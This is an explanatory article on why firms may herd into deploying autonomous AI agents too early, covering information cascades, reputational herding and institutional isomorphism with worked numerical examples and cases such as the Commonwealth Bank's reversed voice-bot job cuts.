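# Competitive herding and the premature deployment of autonomous AI systems

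## What herding and premature deployment mean

Competitive herding in AI deployment means that firms adopt AI systems because other firms have. Researchers have studied imitation among firms for decades, in settings including foreign investment and soft drinks. With autonomous AI systems, the worry is that a firm keeping pace with its rivals will deploy one too early. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs and give the work to an AI "voice bot". Weeks later it reversed the cuts, apologised to the staff and called its original assessment an error, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error*.

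The payments company Klarna and the carmaker Ford have also turned back to people for work they had given to AI. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, reports that such reversals are now nicknamed the "AI boomerang" and that it is hard to know how common they are, partly because firms do not always announce them. The job cuts themselves are easy to overestimate. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, found that few firms say AI played a major role in reducing their headcount.

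The bare facts of the Australian case don't show whether the bank acted because other banks were acting, or whether it should have known better in July. These questions are separate, because a firm can be right to copy its rivals, and the first firm to deploy can do so too early out of overconfidence.

### Autonomous AI systems

An autonomous AI system takes actions with little or no human approval of each step. Examples include driverless cars and customer-service agents that grant refunds. An AI agent is an autonomous system that runs on a language model and uses software tools, such as a web browser or a company database, to complete tasks. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents more loosely, requiring only "a degree of autonomy". In that paper, "agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that pursue a goal over a long period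 with minimal supervision.

How much autonomy a system has is partly its developer's choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and they sort agents by the role that remains for the user:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
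- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and acts, and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
- Level 4, approver: the agent needs the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past.
- Level 5, observer: the user watches.

Feng and colleagues illustrate that an agent's level of autonomy does not depend on its ability. They imagine one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, that is asked at each level to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 it suggests search terms while the user reads. At level 3 it drafts the whole research plan, carries it out and comes back for comments, and the user can pause it but may have no way to take control. A very capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must ask before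 every action, while a crude one has high autonomy if it runs unattended on a simple task. Levels 4 and 5 clearly meet the definition of an autonomous system, and level 3 is borderline. Many products sold as agents may fall below level 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

A firm that herds by following a rival into buying an agent still has to decide how freely the agent will run. It can buy early and have a person approve each refund for a year. The firm may then have copied its rival's decision to buy while deciding for itself how cautiously to use the agent.

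Business surveys seldom record that second decision. They tend to merge buying AI, using it to assist staff, and letting it act unsupervised. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) separate the first from the other two in *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, a review of 197 scholarly articles. Adoption means that an organisation commits resources and buys a system, while usage means how often and how intensively employees work with it. They also describe a continuum from augmentation, where people keep oversight and judgement, to automation, where the firm delegates a task in full. They write that most firms are still running pilots. Nathan Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, gives the example of two businesses that both "use" AI: one whose workers need it to make what the business sells, and another that has automated only its customer service.

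Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. TechInformed reports a Federal Reserve comparison in which adoption in the United States in late 2025 was about 18 per cent of firms, 41 per cent of workers or 78 per cent of the labour force, if everyone whose employer had adopted AI is counted. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes an apparent European lead over American firms to a broader question in the European survey. Firms counted as adopters can also make only slight use of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Most of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. None of these figures measures the use of autonomous systems. Studies that find firms imitating one another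 in adopting AI have usually measured purchases or declared use, so the claim that firms also imitate one another in deploying unsupervised agents needs separate evidence.

### Herding and its look-alike

Herding means adopting something at least partly because others have adopted it. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes an investor as herding if she would have stayed out on her own judgement but invests on learning that others are investing, or if she would have invested but holds back on learning that others have held back. By this test, a bank herds on voice bots if it adopts them but would have kept its call centre as it was had it not known what other banks were doing. A firm can also herd on timing, by deploying an agent now because its competitors have, when it would otherwise have waited two years.

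Firms can also move together without copying one another, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call "spurious herding". They give the example of a sudden rise in interest rates, which makes shares less attractive and leads many investors to sell. This looks like herding, but each investor would have sold without knowing what the others were doing. A better AI model or a lower price has the same effect. If a developer releases a model that can finally handle billing disputes, a dozen insurers with similar call centres may install it within the same few months, each for its own good reasons. Spurious herding is an efficient response to news, while true herding may or may not be efficient.

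The two are hard to tell apart, and Bikhchandani and Sharma concede that doing so may be impossible. A record of who adopted what, and when, looks much the same in either case. The New York Fed's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) criticizes empirical work on markets for simply looking for clusters of trades and calling them herding. The usual remedy is to remove the effect of public news first and see whether any clustering remains. Any remaining clustering still does not show why people followed one another, because trading records do not include motives. This method is hard to apply to AI because a new model reaches most of its potential buyers at about the same time. Researchers need to find firms that received the same news about the technology but saw different amounts of adoption among their rivals.

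### Following information and answering rivals

Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, sort theories of business imitation into two families. In information-based imitation, a firm follows others because it thinks they know something it does not. In rivalry-based imitation, a firm matches its competitors to keep up with them or to soften competition, and may do so even when it knows as much as they do.

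The two families make different predictions about whom a firm will copy. Firms that copy for information should follow larger companies, which others presume to be better informed, while firms that copy out of rivalry should follow companies similar to themselves in size or original industry. The same researchers had already tested these predictions in *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999), which examined new products in the Japanese soft-drink industry, where manufacturers duplicated one another's ranges far more than American ones did. Honey drinks were a typical case. A maker of edible oils launched the first in 1985, and sales grew slowly. The much better-known Suntory followed in 1986, and in 1989 alone 28 firms brought out a honey drink.

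Both patterns appeared, but at different stages. Firms entered new categories after larger competitors had, and within established categories they tended to match competitors with similar resources. This evidence does not cleanly separate the two patterns. A large firm's entry may itself create demand, in which case its followers are responding to a real change in the market. Firms in the same industry also share a way of seeing things as well as a set of customers, so information could also explain why they imitate each other.

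Which kind of herding prevails seems to depend on how much uncertainty firms face. *Three Essays on Competitive Dynamics and Imitation* (Li Pira, 2015) summarises Lieberman and Asaba as arguing that firms copy the most successful companies when uncertainty is high and their direct competitors when it is low. By that reasoning, the first wave of AI agents in an industry should result more from firms presuming that others know more than they do, and later waves more from rivalry. This prediction comes from studies of other products and may not hold for AI agents.

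Some motives do not fit neatly into either family. A manager might install an agent so that nobody can blame her for falling behind, without having learned anything about the agent or necessarily caring about her competitors' sales. Asaba and Lieberman group this kind of copying with the information theories because matching others makes a decision look legitimate, but it is distinct enough to need separate treatment. In practice, the motives occur together. One interviewee in *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), a study of readiness for AI in general rather than for autonomous systems, described the questions that firms face: "Hey, we've seen competitor X doing this". Such a remark gives the firm information, alerts it to a rival and puts pressure on it to justify itself.

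### Two standards for "premature"

A deployment is premature if, on the evidence available at the time, waiting or testing further would have had a higher expected value. That value can be judged by a private standard, which includes only the firm's own gains and losses, or a social standard, which also includes costs to others that the firm ignores.

A hypothetical example illustrates the standards. Suppose a firm can launch a customer-service agent today, with a 60 per cent chance that it works and earns $10 million and a 40 per cent chance that it fails and costs $12 million. The expected value of launching today is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = $1.2 million. Suppose also that six months of trials, at a cost of $1 million, would reveal whether the agent works, and that launching a working agent after the trials would earn $8 million. The expected value of waiting is then 0.6 × 8 − 1 = $3.8 million.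 Launching today is premature because waiting has a higher expected value, even though launching today is profitable on average and even if the agent turns out to work.

Competition makes delay more expensive. If rivals would win so many customers in those six months that a late launch earned only $3 million, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 3 − 1 = $0.8 million, and the firm would be right, by the private standard, to launch at once.

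Launching today can still fail the social standard. If a broken agent also costs customers $5 million in wrong answers and wasted hours, and the firm pays none of it, launching today is worth 1.2 − 0.4 × 5 = −$0.8 million to society as a whole. Waiting keeps its value, because the trials catch the fault before any customer meets it. Delay also costs society less than it costs the firm, since at least part of what a slow firm loses goes to its rivals. But the social standard does not always favour waiting, because other companies learn from an early adopter's mistakes for free, and a firm that considers only its own profit ignores that benefit.

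Because the test refers to the evidence available at the time, a bad outcome alone does not show that a decision was premature. A firm that tries an agent on a small scale, finds that it performs poorly and withdraws it may have acted correctly. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the Commonwealth Bank's customer service calls increased after it introduced its bot, but that increase alone would prove little. The bank's statement that its assessment of the 45 jobs "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" is better evidence, because it concerns what the bank could have known in July. However, the statement is about the job cuts, not the bot. If the bank had kept its staff while it monitored the bot's performance, it might not have had to reverse anything.

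### Four explanations and an opposing case

There are four competing explanations for why firms adopt a system before the evidence justifies it. The first is learning. Firms treat other firms' choices as evidence of what a system is worth, which can lead to an information cascade, where each firm rationally ignores its own evidence and follows the earlier choices. The second is approval. Managers copy one another because being wrong alone harms a career more than being wrong with others, and organisations copy one another to look legitimate in their field. The third is management fashion, a short-lived belief, spread by consultants, vendors, the press and business schools, that a technique is at the forefront of progress. The fourth is racing. A firm deploys early because it gains more from deploying when its rivals deploy, or because it wants the advantage of being first before a rival gets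 it. (A firm that deploys first to get this advantage isn't following anyone, so it is racing but not herding in the strict sense.) The opposing view is that early deployment is mostly sound, because firms are responding to real improvements and learning things they can only learn by using the systems.

These accounts differ on five questions. The first is whether deployment is premature at all, and by which standard. Racing, for instance, can make haste wise for each firm but harmful to everyone else. The second is whether firms follow one another or only react to the same news. The third is whether following makes the deployed systems riskier. The fourth is whether competition cuts safety investment, meaning the money, time and staff that go into testing, monitoring, human oversight and safeguards. The fifth is when firms reverse course. If they have been inferring the technology's value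 from one another's choices, a little new information could make many of them withdraw at once, whereas firms that judged the technology for themselves should withdraw one by one, as their own results come in.

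## The view that firms infer value from others' choices

A firm that finds an AI agent hard to judge can look at what other firms have done. If an insurer's competitors have all installed a claims-handling agent, and presumably tested it first, the insurer has some reason to think such agents work. But the competitors may have reasoned the same way, in which case their choices are much weaker evidence than they seem.

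*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this idea with 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip. All the tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour restaurant B. The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first person's tip favoured A. That tip cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51 per cent chance and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the people behind her learn nothing about it from her choice. They reason as she did, and all 100 people end up at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

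### How a cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses a choice between adopting something and rejecting it. To apply the analysis to firms and AI, suppose a system is equally likely to be good or worthless. Firms decide in a fixed order, and each adopts the system if it thinks the system is more likely to be good than worthless. Each firm has one private signal, such as the result of a pilot, which is right with probability p, where p is greater than one half. One firm's signal being wrong does not make another's more likely to be wrong. Each firm sees what earlier firms chose but not their signals. It updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that the system is good by how many times more likely each observation would be if the system were good than if it were worthless.

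1. The first firm has only its own signal. It adopts if the signal is good and rejects if it is bad.
2. The second firm infers the first firm's signal from its choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If the two signals conflict, they cancel out and the firm tosses a coin.
3. If the first two firms both adopted, the third adopts even if its own signal is bad. It knows that the first firm had a good signal and that the second probably did, and together these outweigh one bad signal. Two rejections likewise lead it to reject. If the first two firms chose differently, the third firm learns nothing from them and follows its own signal.

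When the third firm ignores its own signal, other firms can't infer that signal from its choice. The fourth firm therefore faces the same problem and makes the same choice, as does every firm after it. This is an information cascade, which begins once the numbers of adoptions and rejections differ by two and lasts until new information arrives from outside.

### A worked example

Suppose the system is worthless and signals are right 70 per cent of the time. The first firm has a 0.3 probability of getting a good signal and adopting. The second firm then adopts if its own signal is also good (probability 0.3), or if its signal is bad and the coin favours adoption (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35). The chance that both adopt, which starts a wrong cascade, is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The chance that both reject, which starts a right one, is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases, one firm adopts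 and the other rejects, and the process starts again with the next pair. The eventual chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or about 25 per cent, however many firms follow.

The third firm can reasonably adopt even if its own pilot goes badly. Two adoptions in a row are about three times as likely if the system is good (0.595) as if it is worthless (0.195), so seeing them raises the firm's estimate of the probability that the system is good from 50 to 75 per cent. A bad pilot lowers that estimate to 57 per cent, which still favours adoption. If the thousandth firm has a bad pilot, its estimate is also 57 per cent, because the 997 adoptions after the first two added no evidence.

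The general formula for the eventual probability of a wrong cascade is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

The table compares this with the error rate of a firm that uses only its own signal, and with that of 11 firms that share their signals and go with the majority.

| Accuracy of each signal | Wrong when deciding alone | Wrong cascade | Wrong after pooling 11 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
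| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

If each firm's pilot gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, seeing everyone else's choices reduces the error rate only from 30 to 25 per cent. If 101 firms pooled their pilot results instead, the majority result would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

The exact figures depend on how firms break ties. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review three decades of work on the theory in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. In a working-paper version (2021), they assume that a firm with evenly balanced evidence follows its own signal instead of tossing a coin. Early choices then reveal more, and the chance of a wrong cascade when signals are 70 per cent accurate is about 15.5 per cent, still far higher than the chance of error if firms pooled their signals.

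The basic model does not favour adoption over rejection. If the system had been good, firms would have wrongly rejected it with the same 25 per cent probability. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch suggest that a similar process delayed the adoption of hybrid corn in Iowa, where farmers adopted it on average nine years after first hearing of it. To explain why firms would deploy AI too early rather than too late, the theory needs a further assumption, such as that adoptions are easier to see than rejections.

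A firm that joins a wrong cascade has still made the best choice for itself on the evidence it had. But its choice hurts the firms that decide later, which would have benefited if it had acted on its own pilot. Banerjee calls this the "herd externality". He shows that people who did not yet know their place in the order of decisions might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

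### Why cascades are fragile

A cascade rests on the evidence of the few firms that decided before it began, so a little public information can end it. Suppose a thousand firms in the example have adopted, and a public trial no more reliable than one firm's pilot then finds that the system fails. The probability that the system is good falls from 75 to 57 per cent, and the next firm goes back to following its own signal. If the public trial is right 90 per cent of the time, a negative result outweighs the thousand adoptions and a good pilot combined, so the next firm rejects the system whatever the result of its own pilot.

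Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch offer a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3 per cent because the villagers thought the hybrid tasted worse. But the growers could taste the corn themselves, so the fall may have resulted as much from direct experience as from the weakness of the original evidence.

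Cascades are more fragile than other forms of conformity. Conformity becomes harder to break as more firms join if firms penalise those that deviate, or if each firm gains more from a technology as others adopt it. A cascade of a thousand firms, however, is no harder to break than a cascade of three. If the spread of AI agents were a cascade, a few credible published trials should be enough to change many firms' plans.

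Repeated public evidence also makes a cascade more likely to be correct. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculate that 81 per cent of cascades are correct when signals are 75 per cent accurate. The figure rises to 98 per cent if an average of ten comparable signals become public over 1,000 decisions.

Information that arrives before anyone has decided can do harm, though. Suppose the first firm's signal is 71 per cent accurate and everyone else's is 70 per cent. The second firm then defers to the first, and so do all the others. The whole industry relies on one signal and is wrong 29 per cent of the time instead of 25. A large technology company that deploys an agent early could have this effect if other firms think it is slightly better informed than they are. The Japanese soft-drink makers that followed larger competitors into new categories may have reasoned this way.

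### Choosing when to act

Real firms can choose when to adopt, rather than deciding in a fixed order. Waiting lets them learn from others but delays whatever the system would earn them. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes several models with this option. In one, by Zhang, firms differ in how good their information is, and each knows only the quality of its own. The best-informed firm has the least to gain from watching others, so it moves first, and the rest follow immediately. An industry that has done nothing for a long time can therefore adopt all at once because of one firm's signal.

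Waiting can also make adoption too slow. Each firm wants another to go first and ignores how its own early move would benefit others. In a model by Chamley and Gale, firms read one another's hesitation as bad news, and investment can stop altogether. The option to wait therefore helps explain sudden rushes, but it doesn't make premature deployment the usual result.

The review also covers a model by Caplin and Leahy in which firms start projects, receive new signals over time and can end the projects. Firms carry on for a while with no visible change, and then many end their projects at about the same time. Eventually they have enough signals to know the project's value, so wrong cascades don't last. This model fits a firm that runs an AI agent every day better than a model in which firms make a single irrevocable choice.

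### When failed pilots stay private

The basic model assumes that everyone sees rejections as clearly as adoptions, which is unlikely with AI agents. A firm that launches an agent may issue a press release, while one that drops an agent after a disappointing pilot has little reason to tell anybody.

Suppose that ten firms each pilot the same AI agent, and each pilot has a 70 per cent chance of correctly showing whether the agent works. Each firm acts only on its own result. Three get good results and announce that they have deployed the agent, while seven get bad results and say nothing. An observer who thinks the three announced pilots were the only ones will put the probability that the agent works at 93 per cent, while one who knows all ten results will put it at 3 per cent.

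A careful observer who knows that failures go unannounced will discount the three announcements and treat silence from firms that could have deployed as mildly bad news. But she can't fully correct for the hidden failures without knowing how many firms ran pilots. Hidden failures mislead observers most when observers forget about them, which departs from the original theory's assumption of perfect rationality. However, hidden failures add a bias towards adoption that the basic model lacks.

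It would help if firms published their results as well as their choices, but this would not remove the problem. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case in which everyone can see exactly how well each option has worked for those who tried it. If the first option tried gives an acceptable return, later decision-makers may stay with it and never test an alternative whose return could be twice as high. Insurers could likewise settle on the first claims agent that works tolerably well.

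### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested the theory by giving people private signals and having them guess in turn. In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), each participant saw a private draw from one of two urns and then publicly predicted which urn it came from. Participants heard earlier predictions but did not see earlier draws, and they earned money for a correct answer. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the theory allowed one. Hung and Plott repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001) and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, in which they also observed substantial cascades.

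In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker pooled the data from many such experiments and concluded that people follow others less often than they should. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a 2012 comment on his paper by Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, gives his figures. When going against their own signal was the better bet, participants did so only 44 per cent of the time. They were as likely to abandon their signal as to follow it only when the evidence put the odds against it at about two to one, whereas a rational person would abandon it at anything better than even odds.

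Ziegelmeyer and colleagues argue that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated this stubbornness. He had estimated the reliability of the signals from the experimental data, although the participants knew the true figure. In four treatments, his estimates implied that the first person to guess should go against her own signal, which can never be right. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues assembled 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants in 13 experiments and used the true reliability of the signals. By this measure, people made the better choice 60 per cent of the time when they should have gone against their own signal, and 92 per cent of the time when they should have followed it. They abandoned their signal at odds of about three to two. These mistakes cost participants fairly little money, since they earned 87 per cent of what they could have in the first situation and 93 per cent in the second.

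Both analyses find that people overweight their own evidence, though the corrected analysis finds a smaller bias. This weakens the case that cascades drive herding, because people who rely on their own signals keep revealing them to those who choose later. The bias can even help the group. In one model in the review, a slightly overconfident second decision-maker follows her own signal when she would otherwise toss a coin, and everyone after her decides better on average.

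It is unclear how far this carries over to firms. Participants in these experiments knew how reliable everybody's signals were, while a bank has to guess how thoroughly another bank tested its voice bot. A bank that overestimates its rivals' testing will follow them too readily, even if it weighs its own evidence as the participants did.

### Copying the successful and copying the many

In the cascade model, firms see only what others chose, but in practice they may also notice who is doing well. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulates 1,000 firms that decide whether to adopt a digital technology. The technology is generic, not an autonomous AI system. Each firm observes a few neighbours, four on average in the main runs. Adopters' growth averages 150 per cent per period but varies much more than that of other firms, which averages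 15 per cent.

The simulation compares two rules for imitation. Under the first, copying the many, a firm adopts the technology when a large enough share of all its neighbours have adopted it. Under the second, copying the successful, the firm counts only neighbours worth more than itself. The average firm requires a share of 70 per cent under either rule. In the main comparison, 1 per cent of firms have the technology at the start, and one firm in ten is unusually willing to adopt it.

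When firms copied successful firms, adoption spread rapidly in 99 per cent of runs and typically reached 90 per cent of firms. When they copied the majority, it never spread rapidly and typically stopped at 1.2 per cent. When firms adopted at random at a fixed rate, adoption slowly reached half of them.

The starting conditions explain much of this contrast. A typical firm that copies the many must see three of its four neighbours adopt, which almost never happens when only one firm in 100 has adopted at the start. A firm that copies the successful may have only one neighbour worth more than itself, and if that neighbour has adopted, then all of its more valuable neighbours have. When Almirall and colleagues required at least two successful adopters among the four neighbours, the cascades disappeared. They returned when firms observed around 50 neighbours and more firms had the technology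 at the outset. Under the original rule, cascades also disappeared when firms observed 100 neighbours or more.

The technology in this simulation is always worth having, so the results cannot show firms rushing into a bad one. A cascade also requires a large benefit, and none occurred when adopters grew only one and a half to two times as fast as other firms. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment, so few firms using AI of any kind seem to have such a large advantage yet. Firms may still copy a successful company that uses AI agents, though its success may have other causes.

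### How well AI agents fit the theory

The cascade model requires that outsiders see firms' choices much more easily than the results, and this is where AI agents fit it best. A bank's competitors learn that it has launched an agent, but seldom how many of the agent's answers were wrong or how much time staff spent correcting them. Bussewitz noted of the "AI boomerang" that firms do not always announce when they reverse a decision.

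The cascade model fits less well in other respects. A firm decides about an agent many times, as when it renews a contract or extends the agent to new tasks, and by then it has its own results. Trials are also cheap. A firm can test a customer-service agent on last year's enquiries before any customer uses it, and better private evidence makes wrong cascades rarer, as the table shows. But because a trial still costs something, a firm that can watch others has less reason to run one.

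AI products also change every few months, so a choice that another firm made last year may be evidence about a system that no longer exists. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which, after 100 decisions, there is a 5 per cent chance that the right choice has changed. That possibility is enough to make the next decision-maker rely on her own signal again, and the group's behaviour has a more than 9 per cent chance of reversing. If such changes can happen at any time, cascades still form but do not last. Firms would then switch course more often than the technology warrants, but they would not stay wrong for long.

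A firm also chooses how much work to give an agent and how freely the agent may act. In theory, these choices reveal far more than whether the firm uses an agent at all, because a doubtful firm would hand over 5 per cent of its calls and a confident firm would hand over half. Competitors benefit only if they learn the percentage, and an announcement that a firm "uses AI agents" does not include it.

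Other pressures are easy to mistake for a cascade. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms deciding whether to adopt AI and presents one of them, a cautious financial company, as a case of cascade pressure. The company adopts because a high adoption rate suggests that "we're falling behind competitors if we wait longer". That is mainly a worry about rivals, not an inference that the product works. A company afraid of falling behind might adopt even after learning that its competitors had never tested the system, whereas a company in a true cascade would lose interest.

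## The view that firms and managers copy others to gain approval

A firm in an information cascade copies others because it thinks those firms know whether a system works. Firms may also copy to win approval. Customers, investors and regulators may think better of a bank that has an AI agent, and the manager who bought the agent is less likely to be blamed if it fails when every other bank bought one too. People who copy for these reasons may privately doubt that the agent works, and they have little reason to find out.

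### Three kinds of isomorphism

Sociologists use "isomorphism" for the process by which organisations in one field come to resemble each other. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) distinguishes coercive, normative and mimetic forms.

Coercive isomorphism comes from political influence, cultural expectations or pressure from organisations that a firm depends on. If a supermarket chain requires its suppliers to negotiate with its AI purchasing agent, the suppliers might install their own agents to keep their contracts. Laws can spread safeguards in the same way. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. If heads of customer service take the same courses and attend the same conferences, they may all come to see an AI agent as part of a well-run call centre. Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. A bank that can't tell how well a voice bot will handle complaints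 might install one because a respected bank has.

DiMaggio and Powell link isomorphism, the process by which organisations become alike, to unclear goals and uncertain technology. A warehouse can count how many parcels a robot sorts per hour, so its managers can defend their decision with numbers. Call-centre managers may disagree about whether an AI agent should cut costs, shorten queues or reduce complaints, and a pilot can succeed on one measure and fail on another. They can then defend their decision most easily by pointing to what respected firms do. But uncertainty also gives firms more reason to learn from one another. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, note that copying may be a low-effort way to find a useful solution when few people understand a technology. More copying under uncertainty therefore doesn't show that firms want approval.

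Similarity between firms that use AI is also weak evidence of copying. Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, argue that AI tools can make organisations alike from the inside, because the tools learn from many organisations' data and tend to select whatever suits the average user. An email program that suggests "this finds you well" to everyone who types "I hope" makes their emails more alike, even though none of them meant to imitate anyone.

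### Early and late adopters

One way to look for approval-seeking is to compare early adopters with late ones, as Tolbert and Zucker did in their 1983 study of how civil service reform spread among American cities. A city's own needs helped to predict early adoption more than later adoption. The usual interpretation is that early adopters respond to their own needs, while later ones adopt a practice because it has become conventional. If AI agents spread this way, companies with huge call centres would install them first, and companies with few calls to answer would follow because modern companies were expected to have them.

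Staw and Epstein report an objection by the sociologist W. Richard Scott that most such evidence shows only that need explains adoption less over time, not that a wish for approval explains it more. Other causes could produce the same pattern. The price of an AI agent may fall until even a firm with few calls can save money with one. Late adopters in an information cascade also ignore their own circumstances, but they care only about whether the system works.

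### Why a manager may follow a project she doubts

Managers have their own careers to protect. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers concerned about their reputations may "simply mimic the investment decisions of other managers" and ignore substantial information of their own. This behavior, known as reputational herding, can be rational for the manager even though it is inefficient for society.

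The following example uses the model as set out by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*. Suppose two managers at different firms decide in turn whether to invest in an AI agent. The agent is equally likely to work, which earns $10 million, or to fail, which costs $12 million. Half of all managers are able, but nobody knows which half, including the managers themselves. Each gets a private signal, such as her interpretation of a pilot test. An able manager's signal is right 70 per cent of the time, and a poor manager's is right 50 per cent of the time. The managers care only about how able future employers think they are, and employers eventually learn whether the agent works.

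The first manager gets a good signal and invests, but the second gets a bad one. The two signals cancel, so the odds are even again. Investing would lose the second manager's firm $1 million on average, so she ought to refuse.

Whether she refuses depends on how the signals of able managers are related. Scharfstein and Stein assume they are correlated, so able managers tend to see the same evidence and make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, two able managers always get the same signal, so if two managers' signals differ, at least one of them is poor. The table shows how likely employers think it is that the second manager is able, if they assume she follows her own signal.

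| Second manager's choice and the result | Able managers always get the same signal | Able managers' signals are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, agent works | 64% | 58% |
| Invests, agent fails | 53% | 38% |
| Refuses, agent fails | 47% | 58% |
| Refuses, agent works | 20% | 38% |
| **Average if she invests** | **58%** | **48%** |
| **Average if she refuses** | **33%** | **48%** |

If able managers always get the same signal, employers think the second manager is more likely to be able when she fails alongside the first (53 per cent) than when she is right alone (47 per cent). She therefore invests. Employers may realise that anyone in her position would invest. They would then learn nothing from her choice, and their estimate would stay at 50 per cent, which is still higher than the 33 per cent she can expect if she refuses.

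If able managers' signals are independent, employers judge a manager who decides after another only by whether her choice turns out to be right. When both choices are equally likely to be right, she gains nothing by following the other manager. Scharfstein and Stein concluded from cases like this that reputational herding requires able managers' errors to be at least partly correlated.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this conclusion holds only in a special case, which here is even starting odds. If everyone had initially thought the agent had a 52 per cent chance of working, investing would be slightly more likely to look right than refusing after the two signals cancelled. The second manager would expect a reputation of 48.3 per cent if she invested and 47.5 per cent if she refused. She would therefore invest even with independent signals, although her firm would lose $0.56 million on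 average. Correlated signals would give her a further reason to follow, since they let managers share the blame.

Correlation matters more when managers know something about their own ability. With even odds again, if some managers have private reasons to put their chance of being able between 52 and 67 per cent, the second manager is certain to ignore her signal only when able managers' signals are correlated. Above 67 per cent, herding breaks down even with correlated signals, because confident managers gain by showing they trust their own judgement. Some less able managers then contradict the first manager when they should have agreed, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding".

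The assumption that able managers receive correlated signals seems reasonable for AI agents. Managers at rival banks watch the same vendors' demonstrations and read the same test results, so the able ones would probably all miss the same hidden fault. The assumption that managers care only about their reputations is less realistic. A manager who owns the firm bears the whole loss from a bad agent and has no future employer to impress. If reputation drives adoption, hired managers should follow their peers more closely than owners do.

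Without such a comparison, reputational herding is hard to tell from an information cascade. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the two can produce identical choices when signals are independent.

### What adopters gain

Both the sociological and the economic accounts imply that firms and managers can win approval for adopting something even if it does not work. Researchers can test this by measuring approval directly. Earlier studies had done so for banks and hospitals, but regulators and accreditation bodies can punish those organisations for being different. Staw and Epstein studied 100 of the largest American industrial companies, across 25 industries, and these companies had more freedom to choose. The study covered quality programmes, teams and employee "empowerment", which were popular management techniques in the early 1990s, and did not cover technology.

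They measured each company's association with these techniques in three ways. They counted press articles that mentioned the company alongside a technique, adjusting for the company's size. They calculated what share of the company's press coverage these articles made up, which is harder for a publicity department to inflate. They also used an earlier study, based on interviews with senior managers, to identify 36 companies that had made serious efforts to carry out total quality management, a company-wide programme for reducing defects. They measured reputation using *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives, outside directors and financial analysts.

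Staw and Epstein found that being associated with the techniques had no significant effect on a combined measure of companies' returns on sales, assets and equity over three, four or five years. Over one year, companies with a larger share of coverage about the techniques did slightly worse. Yet these companies were more admired, and survey respondents rated them as more innovative and better managed. Total quality management was associated with a gain of about a third of a point in reputation between 1991 and 1995, on a scale where the average company scored 6.7. Press coverage improved reputation beyond the effect of carrying out the programme. Ratings of financial soundness did not rise, which suggests that respondents were more easily swayed on qualities they could not check.

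Chief executives of companies associated with the techniques also received higher salaries and bonuses, after allowing for company size, performance and earlier pay. The techniques had no effect on long-term pay, such as share options. Staw and Epstein point out that this kind of pay usually depends on performance. A board that wants to discourage fashionable but useless projects could therefore link more of its executives' pay to results.

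The study's authors acknowledge its limits. Company-wide profits may hide improvements in particular plants, and the techniques may have had benefits that accounts leave out, such as lower staff turnover. The rewards also do not prove that chief executives adopted the techniques to gain approval, since they may have sincerely believed in the techniques and gained admiration by accident.

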